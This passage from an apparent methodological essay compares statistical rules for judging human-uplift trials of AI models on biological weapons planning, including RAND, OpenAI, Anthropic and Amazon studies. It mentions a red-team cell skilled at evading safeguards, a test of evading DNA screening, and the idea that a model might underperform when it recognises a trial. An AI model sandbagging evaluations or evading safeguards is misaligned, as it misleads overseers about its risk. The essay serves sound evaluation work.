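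The choice affected only one of the two thresholds. The panels' average chances of delivering the weapon were 7% and 25%, both below the 26% that Amazon required, so any average of the two would also have been below it.

### Should the weakest part decide?

The argument for weakest-link scoring is that an attack needs every essential part to work, so excellent operations can't make up for biology that does nothing. Examiners in medicine make candidates pass every part of an exam for a similar reason, since good communication won't protect a patient from a doctor who doesn't know enough medicine.

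This strictness makes the results less reliable, however. Onishi used data from 251 candidates who took a four-part exam between 2015 and 2017. If candidates had to pass every part, 47 would have failed, compared with 12 if strong parts could make up for weak ones. Reliability was 0.33 under the strict rule and 0.86 under the compensatory one. The two figures are different statistics, one for pass–fail decisions and one for scores, so the gap between them may exaggerate the difference. But a candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of four independent parts has only an 81% chance of passing them all, so the strict rule will fail some good candidates through bad luck.

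It is less clear that the minimum is too noisy for comparing two arms. The table gives approximate power for the kind of trial in the previous section, with five stages, 25 people per arm, a correlation of 0.3 between stages and a one-sided test at 0.05.

| What the model does | Power using the average | Power using the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 standard deviations at every stage, all equally hard | 84% | 72% |
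| Adds 1 standard deviation at a stage that is much weaker than the rest | 28% | 97% |
| Adds 1 standard deviation at one stage, while another is much weaker | 28% | 5% |

The minimum loses only a little power when the model helps everywhere, and it is far better at detecting help with a bottleneck, but it can't detect the help in the last row at all. Someone who cares only about complete plans may accept that, because the plan would still fail. But the next model or a better-informed user might fix the remaining weakness, so a company that wants early warning would probably like to know that only one obstacle was left.

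Experts can also be wrong about which parts of a plan would fail. Suppose four parts of a plan each have a 90% chance of working, and the grader is sure the fifth will fail. If there is a 10% chance that the grader is mistaken and the fifth part would work, the plan has about a 6.6% chance of success. A plan whose five parts each have a 50% chance of working has only a 3.1% chance. The minimum score ranks the second plan far above the first, although the first is about twice as likely to succeed. When a successful plan would do so much harm, a single expert's zero should rarely be enough to rule it out.

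A failed part may also be fixable. Participants in these studies had hours or weeks, but a real attacker might have months to notice a failure and try again. If each attempt at a step had a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts would give about a 66% chance of at least one success. Retrying wouldn't help with mistakes that the attacker never noticed or that led to an arrest.

Low scores on RAND's scale can refer to either a plan's chance of success or the work it still needs. A 2 means that a plan is "extremely unlikely to succeed", while a 3 means that it needs substantial revision. Multiplying scores makes sense if a low score means that the plan will fail, but adding them makes more sense if it means that the plan needs more work, because the work needed on biology and operations adds up. Experts should therefore know which of the two they are judging.

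The average of separately graded parts is usually the better main measure in a trial of whether a model helps people, because it registers improvements even in plans that would still fail. It is a poor measure of whether those people could carry out an attack, and for that judgement experts should estimate the whole plan's chance of success directly. Either way, researchers should publish the scores for each part. Walsh noted that RAND's plans may have failed for quite different reasons, which readers can't see from a single number, and Mouton and colleagues themselves suggested dividing biology and operations into narrower criteria in future work.

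## The average plan, the plans above a cut-off, and the best plan

Once every plan has a score, researchers still have to sum up each arm. They usually do it in one of three ways:

- The *average score* shows how much the model helps a typical person.
- The *number of plans above a cut-off* shows how many people can write a good plan with the model.
- The *best attempt* shows how far the most capable person got.

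A model can raise the average score, the number of plans that reach a cut-off, or the best score while barely changing another of these measures. If it raises 100 people's scores from 3 to 5 out of 10, the average rises by two points but nobody reaches a cut-off of 8. If it raises four people's scores from 7 to 8 and doesn't help the other 96, four more people reach the cut-off but the average rises by only 0.04 points. If it helps only the best person, whose score goes from 8 to 10, the average rises by 0.02 points and the number of people reaching the cut-off stays the same.

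### OpenAI's cut-off of 8

OpenAI counted the answers that scored at least 8 for accuracy because it thought scores close to a perfect 10 were also worrying. It then repeated the count with cut-offs of 7, 9 and 10.

For each task, OpenAI compared the arms' success rates with Barnard's exact test, which works well in small groups. To combine the tasks, it counted how many of the five each person had reached the cut-off on, and compared these counts between arms with a t-test and a Mann–Whitney test.

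Cut-offs of 7 and 8 gave similar results. More experts reached each cut-off with GPT-4 than without it, but the difference was not significant for any single task or for the combined counts. OpenAI called the effects on the combined counts "moderately large". The finding doesn't seem to depend on choosing 8 over 7, but the two results aren't independent, because everyone who reaches 8 has also reached 7.

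The cut-offs of 9 and 10 were of little use because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. So for the other four tasks, the study can't show whether GPT-4 makes complete success more likely, which is what a cut-off should ideally measure.

### What a cut-off leaves out

A cut-off of 8 treats scores of 1 and 7 as the same result. Statisticians call this *dichotomising*, and it discards information. The table shows how many people a trial needs when it counts plans above a cut-off, compared with a trial of the same power that tests the average. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the model raises them all slightly.

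| Share of plans above the cut-off | People needed, relative to a test of the average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.0 times as many |
| 10% | 2.9 times as many |
| 5% | 4.5 times as many |

The highest cut-offs waste the most information, and they are also the ones that matter most to anyone worried about dangerous plans.

Suppose a trial has 25 people in each arm and the model adds half a standard deviation to everyone's score. A one-sided t-test of the average scores has 54% power. If 10% of the internet-only plans reach the cut-off, about 22% of the model plans will, and Barnard's test has about 26% power to detect the difference. Combining five tasks recovers some of the lost power. If the correlation between tasks is 0.3, a t-test of how many of each person's five plans reach the cut-off has about 63% power, compared with 84% for a t-test of their total scores.

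Cut-offs can also magnify small disagreements between graders. If the cut-off is 8, scoring an answer 7 instead of 8 barely changes the average, but it determines whether the answer counts as a success.

Counting the plans above a cut-off works better than comparing averages when a model helps a few people a lot and everyone else not at all. If the model raises one person in five by three standard deviations, a t-test with 25 people per arm has about 48% power, because the few very high scores also increase the spread. Counting the plans more than two standard deviations above the internet-only average gives about 61%. Nobody knows in advance which kind of help a new model will give, so it makes sense to look at both the average and the count.

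### The claim that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed

Marcus called OpenAI's cut-off arbitrary, objected that thresholds "throw away information", and pointed out that a real group could work together for much longer than the participants did. But one of his most striking claims depends on that cut-off. On the formulation task, 1 of 25 experts scored at least 8 with the internet alone, compared with 4 of 25 with GPT-4. Marcus suggested this could mean experts were four times more likely to "succeed" with a language model, and found it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the press had noted it.

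Only five experts reached the cut-off, four of them in the model arm, and these numbers are too small to support much. If GPT-4 made no difference, that split is due to the random assignment alone. Of the 2,118,760 ways to choose five people from 50, 369,380 include at least four from the model arm, so the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is about 0.17.

Barnard's test, which OpenAI used, does not treat the total of five successes as fixed. It usually has more power in small trials, and here it gives a p-value of about 0.12. Neither p-value includes a correction for multiple comparisons, so Marcus's objection to the Bonferroni method does not apply to this result. With one success in the internet arm, the model arm would have needed six successes for Fisher's test to be significant at 0.05, and nine with a correction for five tasks.

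A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, so GPT-4 might have halved the experts' chance of reaching 8 or made it many times higher. If a stricter grader had given two of the four successful answers a 7, the ratio would have been two instead of four.

Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results for all five. If GPT-4 did not help and the tasks were independent, the chance that at least one would look this favourable could be as high as 62%.

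Large ratios are also common at high cut-offs, even when the model's effect on the average is moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of half a standard deviation raises the share of plans above a cut-off from 10% to 22%, from 1% to 3.4%, or from 0.1% to 0.5%, depending on the cut-off. The ratio grows from about two to almost five, though the average gain is the same in each case. This is a reason to be cautious about large ratios, but it also means that a modest average gain could multiply the number of very good plans.

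The fourfold difference may still be real. If a trial ten times as large found 10 successes in 250 and 40 in 250, the p-value would be below 0.0001. Marcus suggested a larger follow-up, which is a reasonable response to a result like this.

### Good plans without measured uplift

The Amazon study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* used both averages and a cut-off, and the two methods led to different conclusions. The comparison of average scores showed no material uplift in biology. Experts also rated model-assisted work on a four-level scale, from far short of expert level to beyond it. The researchers had decided that this criterion would be exceeded if at least 10% of the work was rated at expert level or above, and in biology 19% was.

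With 94 biological plans, 19% is about 18 plans, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%, so the result is unlikely to be a sampling fluke. But the figure covers only plans made with the model. If 19% of internet-only plans would also have reached expert level, the model added nothing, and if none would have, it added a lot.

The two results are compatible because one compares arms and the other measures the quality of the work in a single condition. The researchers called expert-level instruction "a baseline capability, not a differentiator", and would have declared uplift only if a model exceeded all their criteria together.

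### When one success is enough

Marcus also argued that it would be "huge" if even one malicious expert created a deadly pathogen. On this view, researchers should pay most attention to the best plan, even if the average plan is poor.

Marcus is right that rare successes matter, but that is a reason to estimate the share of plans above a cut-off that stands for success, not to compare the best score in each arm. The risk depends on how many people try and how likely each is to succeed. If ten people each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%. If a model raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 18.3%. The top score in a small trial is a poor guide to the share of plans above the cut-off.

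The best score tends to be higher in a larger group. The table shows how far above average it will be if scores follow a bell curve and everyone has the same help.

| People in the group | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Doubling a group from four to eight raises its expected best score by 0.4 standard deviations, about as much as many real treatments raise the average. Researchers can correct for this by drawing equal-sized samples from the two arms, but many reports of best attempts omit this correction.

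Grading errors also push the top score upwards. They partly cancel out in an average, but the plan with the highest score is more likely than most to have had a generous grader. If the average is 5, the top score is 9 and the reliability of the grading is 0.70, the top plan's true quality is probably nearer 7.8 (5 + 0.70 × 4). This inflation is about the same in arms of equal size, so it matters less when researchers compare arms than when they compare the best plan with a fixed standard, such as whether it could work.

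Even when the groups are equal and grading is perfect, random assignment determines which arm has the best person. In a trial with 25 people per arm, a lead for the model arm's best plan becomes statistically significant only if the five highest scorers are all in that arm. If the model is useless, the chance of this is about 2.5%, compared with about 5.5% for the top four. A comparison of best attempts has very little power because it ignores almost all participants.

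Finally, a real attacker may not know which plan is best, whereas researchers can find the top plan because experts have graded all of them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how far average and best scores can differ. On an automated test of whether models can get around DNA order screening, the company's open-weight model Beam averaged 27.9%, ranking eleventh of 13 models. When the researchers counted only the best of its three attempts at each problem, it scored 51.6% and ranked fifth.

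An attacker who could recognise the best plan would get the best score, while one who chose at random would get, on average, the mean score. Experts and groups that can test their plans in a laboratory are probably better at choosing than novices, so the best score is more relevant to them.

### RAND's highest-scoring plans

RAND's study of teams planning attacks shows how much the choice of summary can matter. Four main cells used only the internet, and eight also used a model. The table uses the viability scores from Mouton and colleagues, which are on a scale from 1 to 9.

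| Summary of the main cells | Internet only (4 cells) | With a model (8 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| Scoring at least 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Scoring at least 7 ("satisfactory") | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Best plan | 4.32 | 5.11 |

The internet-only cells have the higher average, the two groups have the same share of plans scoring at least 4, and the model cells have the best plan. Someone could therefore support whichever answer they wanted by choosing which summary to report.

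The best-plan comparison is unfair because the model group had twice as many cells as the internet group. If the models made no difference, the top plan would come from a model cell two times in three. One remedy is to pick four of the eight model cells at random and take the best score among them. Over all 70 possible choices, that score averages 4.47, which shrinks the model group's lead from 0.79 points to 0.15. Half of the choices include the plan that scored 5.11. In the other half, the best model plan scores below the internet group's best score of 4.32.

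Both of those top plans came from the second scenario, which the graders considered the easiest for biology. The model cell's plan scored slightly lower on biology (5.50 against 5.75) and led only because it scored higher on operations (4.75 against 3.25). That cell told the researchers it "had more success using the internet" than using the model. This one team had access to a model, but its score doesn't show that the model was the reason for the result.

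The study's highest score, 5.24, came from an extra cell whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards. It started and finished later than the others, so only four experts graded its plan instead of eight, and they did not hold the Delphi discussion. The other plans lost more than half a point on average in that discussion. Subtracting half a point from the extra cell's score would leave it at about 4.7, below the 5.11. Mouton and colleagues attributed the cell's success mainly to careful reading of the academic literature.

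Adding the three extra cells makes the groups even less equal, with 11 model cells against four in the other group. The model cells then include both the best plan and the worst, which scored 1.25. A larger group will often have both extremes, so reporting only the best plan is misleading.

### Anthropic's criteria for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not made generally available. Before each human evaluation, Anthropic had set a benchmark for what would count as a notable capability, and these benchmarks summarized scores in different ways.

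In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a known virus. Anthropic compared the protocols by how many of the rubric's 18 possible critical failures each contained, so a lower score is better.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures | Fewest critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 | Not given in the text |
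| With Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 2 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | 3 |

On average, people with Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer critical failures in their protocols than people with the older Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than an internet-only group of six. But the best protocol from each model group had two critical failures, so the newer model improved the average result without improving the best one.

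Mythos Preview working alone did slightly better on average than people using it, but its best run had three failures, compared with two for the best person. The people had more chances to produce a very good protocol, with 12 attempts to the model's five. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three, which may partly explain why it did better than the group with the newer Opus 4.6.

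Anthropic's benchmark was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the model-assisted group. The group's average was far higher, and even its best protocol had two.

If a single working protocol is dangerous, this is a very lax standard for a developer to meet. Suppose six of the 12 people had written protocols with no critical failures and the other six had made four each. The average would be 2.0, and the result would still not count as notable. One critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so it would be more natural to count the protocols that have none. Nobody in this trial wrote one, but with only 12 people, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%.

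For another trial, Anthropic chose almost the opposite rule, under which one plan could be enough for a notable result. Ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts graded the results. To meet the standard, the graders had to judge that the model had helped substantially, that the plan was credible, and that the results differed from those with earlier models, and no plan met it.

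A single-plan rule reflects the idea that one success is enough, but its strictness depends on the size of the trial. If 5% of users could write a credible plan, a trial of ten people would have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and a trial of 50 would have a 92% chance. A developer could therefore make a worrying result less likely by recruiting fewer people. Larger trials, however, are more prone to false alarms from grading errors. If graders wrongly approved 5% of bad plans, the chance of a false alarm would also be 40% with ten people and 92% with 50. Using several graders, as Anthropic did, should make false alarms less likely.

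The third evaluation was expert red teaming, in which more than a dozen specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated the model themselves. Their scale ran from 0, for no useful information, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would treat a median rating of at least 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capability, which concerns known weapons. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give the model a 4.

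The median was 2, so the model met the CB-1 rule. Only two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4, so it did not come close to meeting the CB-2 rule.

The median has the advantage that one very enthusiastic or very unimpressed expert can't move it much. The one-third rule is a compromise between the average and the best attempt, because it depends on high ratings, but no single expert can decide the result. It could miss a danger in a narrow specialism. If the model gave world-class help in one field and only two members of a panel worked in that field, their ratings would not be enough to reach one-third.

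Anthropic's results don't depend much on these choices, since no plan in either trial was close to workable. But with a slightly stronger model, the average rule for the protocol trial and the single-plan rule for the scenario trial could easily lead to different conclusions.

### How the later trials changed

Anthropic dropped the protocol trial and redesigned the scenario trial for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five teams of three replaced the ten individuals, and each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Every plan had at least one critical gap. The system card gives numerical benchmarks for the automated tests but none for the trials with people, so readers can't tell what result would have counted as notable.

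The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a new exercise on a beneficial task, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialists in plant disease and three generalist biologists each worked with the model and an expert in using it. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

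That may be right, but six teams are too few to show it. If all six were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no arm without the model, so it can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. This is stronger evidence that the model saved time than that it replaced expertise, though the time without AI was estimated rather than measured.

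Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The strongest generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

The average and the best attempt again support different conclusions, but the best attempt is weaker evidence here than it seems. If all five teams were equally good, the best of the three generalist teams would beat at least one of the two specialist teams on any one measure 90% of the time. Doing so on every measure is somewhat more impressive, but the measures are probably closely related. The graders' difficulty in telling the submissions apart is better evidence that the gap was small.

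The Mythos 5.1 card again has no numerical benchmark for the human exercises. The median uplift rating from biology experts was still 2, and no expert had yet given any model a 4. Anthropic published a chart with a dot for each expert's rating, so readers can apply a median, a cut-off or any other rule. It also said that it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

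### One participant with 85% of the points

Reflection AI's trial of Beam, published in November 2026, is an extreme case of one person determining an average. The company recruited people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science or technology. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded the plans on 14 indicators and gave extra credit for getting further through the stages.

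| | Beam (10 people) | Kimi K3 (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People scoring above 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best score | About 4 | 56 |

The Kimi K3 group's average was more than 16 times the other group's, but one participant scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. Both groups' medians were 0 because 17 of the 20 people scored nothing.

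If it made no difference which model people used, the Kimi group would still have led by at least this much about 24% of the time, whenever it included the two highest scorers. Comparing how many people scored above 0 gives a higher p-value of 0.5. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant and that one participant accounted for most of it.

The company nevertheless saw "a slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The data don't support either statement very well. The advantage for Beam depends almost entirely on one person. The trial had no internet-only arm, so it can't measure uplift over the internet, although the many zeros suggest that a typical novice got little useful help from either model in five hours.

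The score of 56 is the most important result in the trial for someone worried about the most capable novice, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an outlier, as scores that distort an average usually are. That participant may have known more than the others, used the model unusually well, or been lucky with the grading. One of the ten participants who used Kimi K3 scored this high, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

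A larger trial could narrow that range, but it would also need an easier or more finely graded task. When 17 out of 20 people score 0, the scores don't separate someone who nearly got started from someone who had no idea how to start. Reflection AI could learn more from the trial it has already run by asking how the highest scorer used the model and whether that person could do as well without it.

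## What a non-significant result shows when missing an effect is costly

A trial can fail to find significant uplift because the model doesn't help, or because the trial was too small to detect an effect. People often mistake the second case for the first. RAND's non-significant result is compatible with a moderate gain, but OpenAI wrote that RAND's researchers "concluded that LLMs do not increase information access at this time", and Marcus referred to "a RAND study claiming no effect".

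*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists "no significant uplift" for GPT-4o and cites RAND's trial, which did not test that model. The trial used models from the summer of 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Marcus also pointed out that nobody can prove a null hypothesis, which is strictly true because no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. But a decision about safety only requires showing that the uplift is smaller than some stated amount, and a large enough trial can do that.

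### How large an effect OpenAI could have found

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that has a good chance, usually 80%, of producing a significant result in a trial. The table gives it for a one-sided t-test with 25 people in each arm. The last column assumes scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Significance level | Tests corrected for | Minimum detectable effect | In points out of 10 |
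|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.7 standard deviations | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.9 standard deviations | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 1.2 standard deviations | 2.3 |

These effects are larger than the smallest gaps that would reach significance. If the true effect equals such a gap, the observed gap will fall below it by chance about half the time.

The experts' average gain in accuracy was 0.88 points. If GPT-4 really raised scores on one task by that much, a test at the 0.001 level would have missed the effect about 95% of the time. To detect it with 80% power, OpenAI would have needed about 160 experts per arm at that level, or about 64 per arm for a single test at the 0.05 level. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and said it would use the data to work out how many people later studies needed.

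Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. At the 0.001 level, a gap has to be at least 0.92 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result will make it look at least 1.8 times as large.

### Choosing a significance level by its costs

OpenAI argued that many statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while false negatives may be worse for a warning system. It asked how researchers should choose their methods in that case, but didn't propose a significance level. One way to choose is to estimate how much harm each kind of error would do.

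Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it raises scores by half a standard deviation, and is otherwise useless to an attacker. A false alarm costs 100 units, for a delayed release and unnecessary safeguards. A missed danger costs 1,000. For a significance level α, the expected cost is:

0.9 × α × 100 + 0.1 × (1 − power) × 1,000

With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test, this gives:

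| Significance level | Power | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8% | 0.1 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0.9 | 73 | 74 |
| 0.05 | 54% | 4.5 | 46 | 51 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 45 | 4 | 49 |

The significance level with the lowest expected cost is about 0.20, four times the usual 0.05. A company that ran no trial and treated every model as dangerous would have an expected cost of 90, slightly less than if it ran the trial and tested at the 0.001 level.

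The best rule is for the company to raise the alarm when the result is at least (1 − *p*)*F*/(*pM*) times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, where *p* is the prior probability of danger, *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss. Here that threshold is 0.9, so the company should raise the alarm when the model arm leads by at least about 0.23 standard deviations, a little less than halfway between no effect and the dangerous effect.

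The next table shows roughly how the best significance level changes with the prior probability and the costs.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

A significance level above 0.5 means flagging possible AI uplift even if the internet-only arm scores slightly higher, because a trial this small can't offer enough reassurance to outweigh the danger of missing a real effect.

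When the chance of danger is 10%, the usual significance level of 0.05 is best if a miss is a little over twice as bad as a false alarm. A level of 0.001 would make sense only if a false alarm were at least five times as bad as a miss, but OpenAI believed a miss was worse.

Adding participants helps much more than choosing a better significance level. With 100 people in each arm and the original costs, the expected cost falls from 36 to about 7. The best significance level is then about 0.04, so the conventional 0.05 is reasonable for a trial of that size.

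### What a lax level costs

At the 0.20 level, a model that provides no uplift causes a false alarm one time in five. If a company tests ten such models in separate trials, the chance of at least one false alarm is 89%. With a 10% prior probability of danger, only about 31% of alarms would be real, compared with about 55% at the 0.05 level. Staff who have seen several false alarms may start to ignore them.

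Companies test one model after another and sometimes compare several with the same control group. Anthropic compared both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview with the same internet-only group of six people. If those six were unusually weak, both models would look more dangerous than they were, or safer if the six were unusually strong.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next, and is fairly small if the company just runs another trial. Suppose it runs a second trial of 25 people per arm whenever the first is significant at the 0.20 level, and acts only if both are significant. A useless model would produce significant results in both trials 4% of the time, and a dangerous one 67% of the time. A single trial with a 4% false-alarm rate would detect only about half of the dangerous models. The company would need the second trial for about a quarter of its models.

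### Testing whether the uplift is small enough

An ordinary test assumes that the model makes no difference unless the data show otherwise. This gives a developer a perverse incentive to run a small, noisy trial, which is less likely to detect an effect.

The simplest remedy is to report an *upper confidence limit*, the largest uplift reasonably compatible with the data. If OpenAI's scores on each task had a standard deviation of 2, and scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the one-sided 95% upper limits on the average accuracy gains would be about 1.5 points for experts and 0.9 for students. The students' true gain could then have been as large as the gain OpenAI observed in the experts.

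An *equivalence test* turns this into a formal decision by reversing the null hypothesis. Drug regulators use such tests to check that a generic drug works about as well as the original. The researchers choose a *margin*, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and assume that the true difference is at least that big unless the data show otherwise. For uplift, only increases matter, so the test is one-sided, like a *non-inferiority test*, which is used to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than the margin. The model passes if the upper confidence limit for its uplift is below the margin.

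With a margin of one point and the assumed standard deviations, the students' result would pass and the experts' would fail. The failure would mean only that the trial hadn't shown GPT-4 was safe for experts to have, not that it was dangerous.

With an equivalence test, a small trial makes it harder for a developer to get a reassuring result. If a model gives no uplift, a trial needs about 50 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below half a standard deviation. If the true uplift is a quarter of a standard deviation, it needs about 200 per arm.

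Someone still has to choose the margin for an equivalence test, and OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise building in a margin of safety and erring on the side of caution when the evidence is limited. That would mean setting the equivalence margin somewhat below the uplift that people think is dangerous.

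A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the uplift exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know. It combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the researchers believed before the trial. If they treated all effects as equally likely, then under the assumed standard deviations there would be an 84% chance that the experts' true gain was above half a point and a 37% chance that it was above one point. With a sceptical prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, those chances would be 58% and 7%. In a trial this small, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so researchers should report results under more than one.

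Anterola and colleagues propose a similar rule for biological risk. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, with a range for their uncertainty, and thousands of simulations would combine these estimates. The rule would trigger an alarm if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a set threshold, such as a doubling of the chance of success, so a 10% chance of an effect that large would be enough. The rule would count only uplift at the stages that currently stop attackers, because further help with the easy stages would make little difference.

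This rule accounts for the harm from missing a real effect much better than a significance test does. But Anterola and colleagues say nobody has yet collected the estimates it needs, and nobody can check them against real attacks, because sophisticated attacks have been so rare.

### Anthropic's uplift ratios

Anthropic has measured uplift as the average score with a model divided by the average score without one, and compared this ratio with numerical thresholds. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies with a human uplift trial of this kind.

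In the trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic had decided that an uplift ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

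The ratio could not have reached the upper threshold. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the model group would have given a ratio of 4.

The text doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the control and Opus 4 averages each have a standard error of 13/√9, or 4.3 points, which is 17% of the control average and 7% of the Opus 4 average. The uncertainty in their ratio is approximately √(17² + 7²), or about 19%, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 3.7. The interval is well above 1, so Opus 4 clearly helped, but it includes values above and below 2.8. If the ± figures are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

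Given this uncertainty, Anthropic sensibly judged that 2.53, though below 2.8, was too close to it to rule out a need for the company's stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and released Opus 4 with them.

On the same assumptions, Sonnet 4's interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2.8. But Anthropic tested an earlier, probably less capable version, so the upper limit may not apply to the released model.

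For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a different and harder trial, in which biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal of increasing capability. The ratio was 1.97, and the results did not meet an alternative criterion based on critical failures either. Opus 4 had scored 1.82 in an earlier version of this trial and 2.53 on bioweapon acquisition, so ratios from different tasks are not interchangeable.

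The average score with Opus 4.5 was 0.668, which implies a control average of about 0.339. To reach a ratio of 2, the model group needed an average of about 0.678. If the rubric had 96 points, as in Anthropic's next version of the trial, that is about one more point per person. The ratio would therefore have reached 2 if one of the ten people in the model group had scored ten points higher, or if one of the 11 people in the control group had scored about five points lower.

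If individual scores again had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. A model with a true ratio of 2.3 would have a measured ratio below 2 about one time in seven, and a model with a true ratio of 1.7 would have one above 2 about one time in nine. A trial would need roughly 5,000 people per arm to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2 with 80% power.

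The ratio also depends on the trial's conditions. Both groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the control average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the Opus 4 trial's control average would give 2.44. That comparison would be unfair because of the extra time, but it shows that a company could change the ratio substantially by changing the deadline.

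Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as below the threshold in this trial, although 1.97 is much closer to 2 than 2.53 is to 2.8. It said the threshold was highly conservative, and it had other evidence about the model, so the decision may well have been right. But this trial provided almost no evidence that the true ratio was below 2. Anterola and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole series, which they say may show nothing but noise. They add that a model may perform worse if it recognises that it is in a trial, which would make a low ratio even less reassuring.

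### Amazon's test for material uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* has the most elaborate decision rule. In that July 2026 study, 67 experts graded plans by 527 non-experts. For biology, Amazon compared 49 plans written from scratch with the model against 90 written without it. It also compared 45 of those 90 plans with versions that the same participants revised using the model the next day.

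Amazon used Wilcoxon tests, which compare scores by rank, with the null hypothesis that the model made no difference. A rise in a metric counted as material uplift only if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the metric's range (one point on an 11-point scale, or 10 percentage points for a probability).

Amazon's rule, which uses a 10% margin, requires evidence of uplift before a model can fail. An equivalence test with the same margin would instead require evidence that the uplift is below the margin before a model can pass. If the true effect on a metric equals the margin, each of the two comparisons has about a 50% chance of falling short of it, and the model fails only if both reach it.

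The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. If experts graded all five stages that participants planned, there were 29 metrics. Correcting for that many would leave the comparison of plans written from scratch with 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. OpenAI could have detected an effect of that size with 25 people per arm and a single uncorrected test.

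On some metrics, the biology results could hardly have reached the 10-point margin. Technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the increase would have been only 2.6 percentage points even if they had given every internet-only plan a 0% chance. A fixed 10-point margin is too wide for rare outcomes, because a model could multiply a small risk several times without coming near it.

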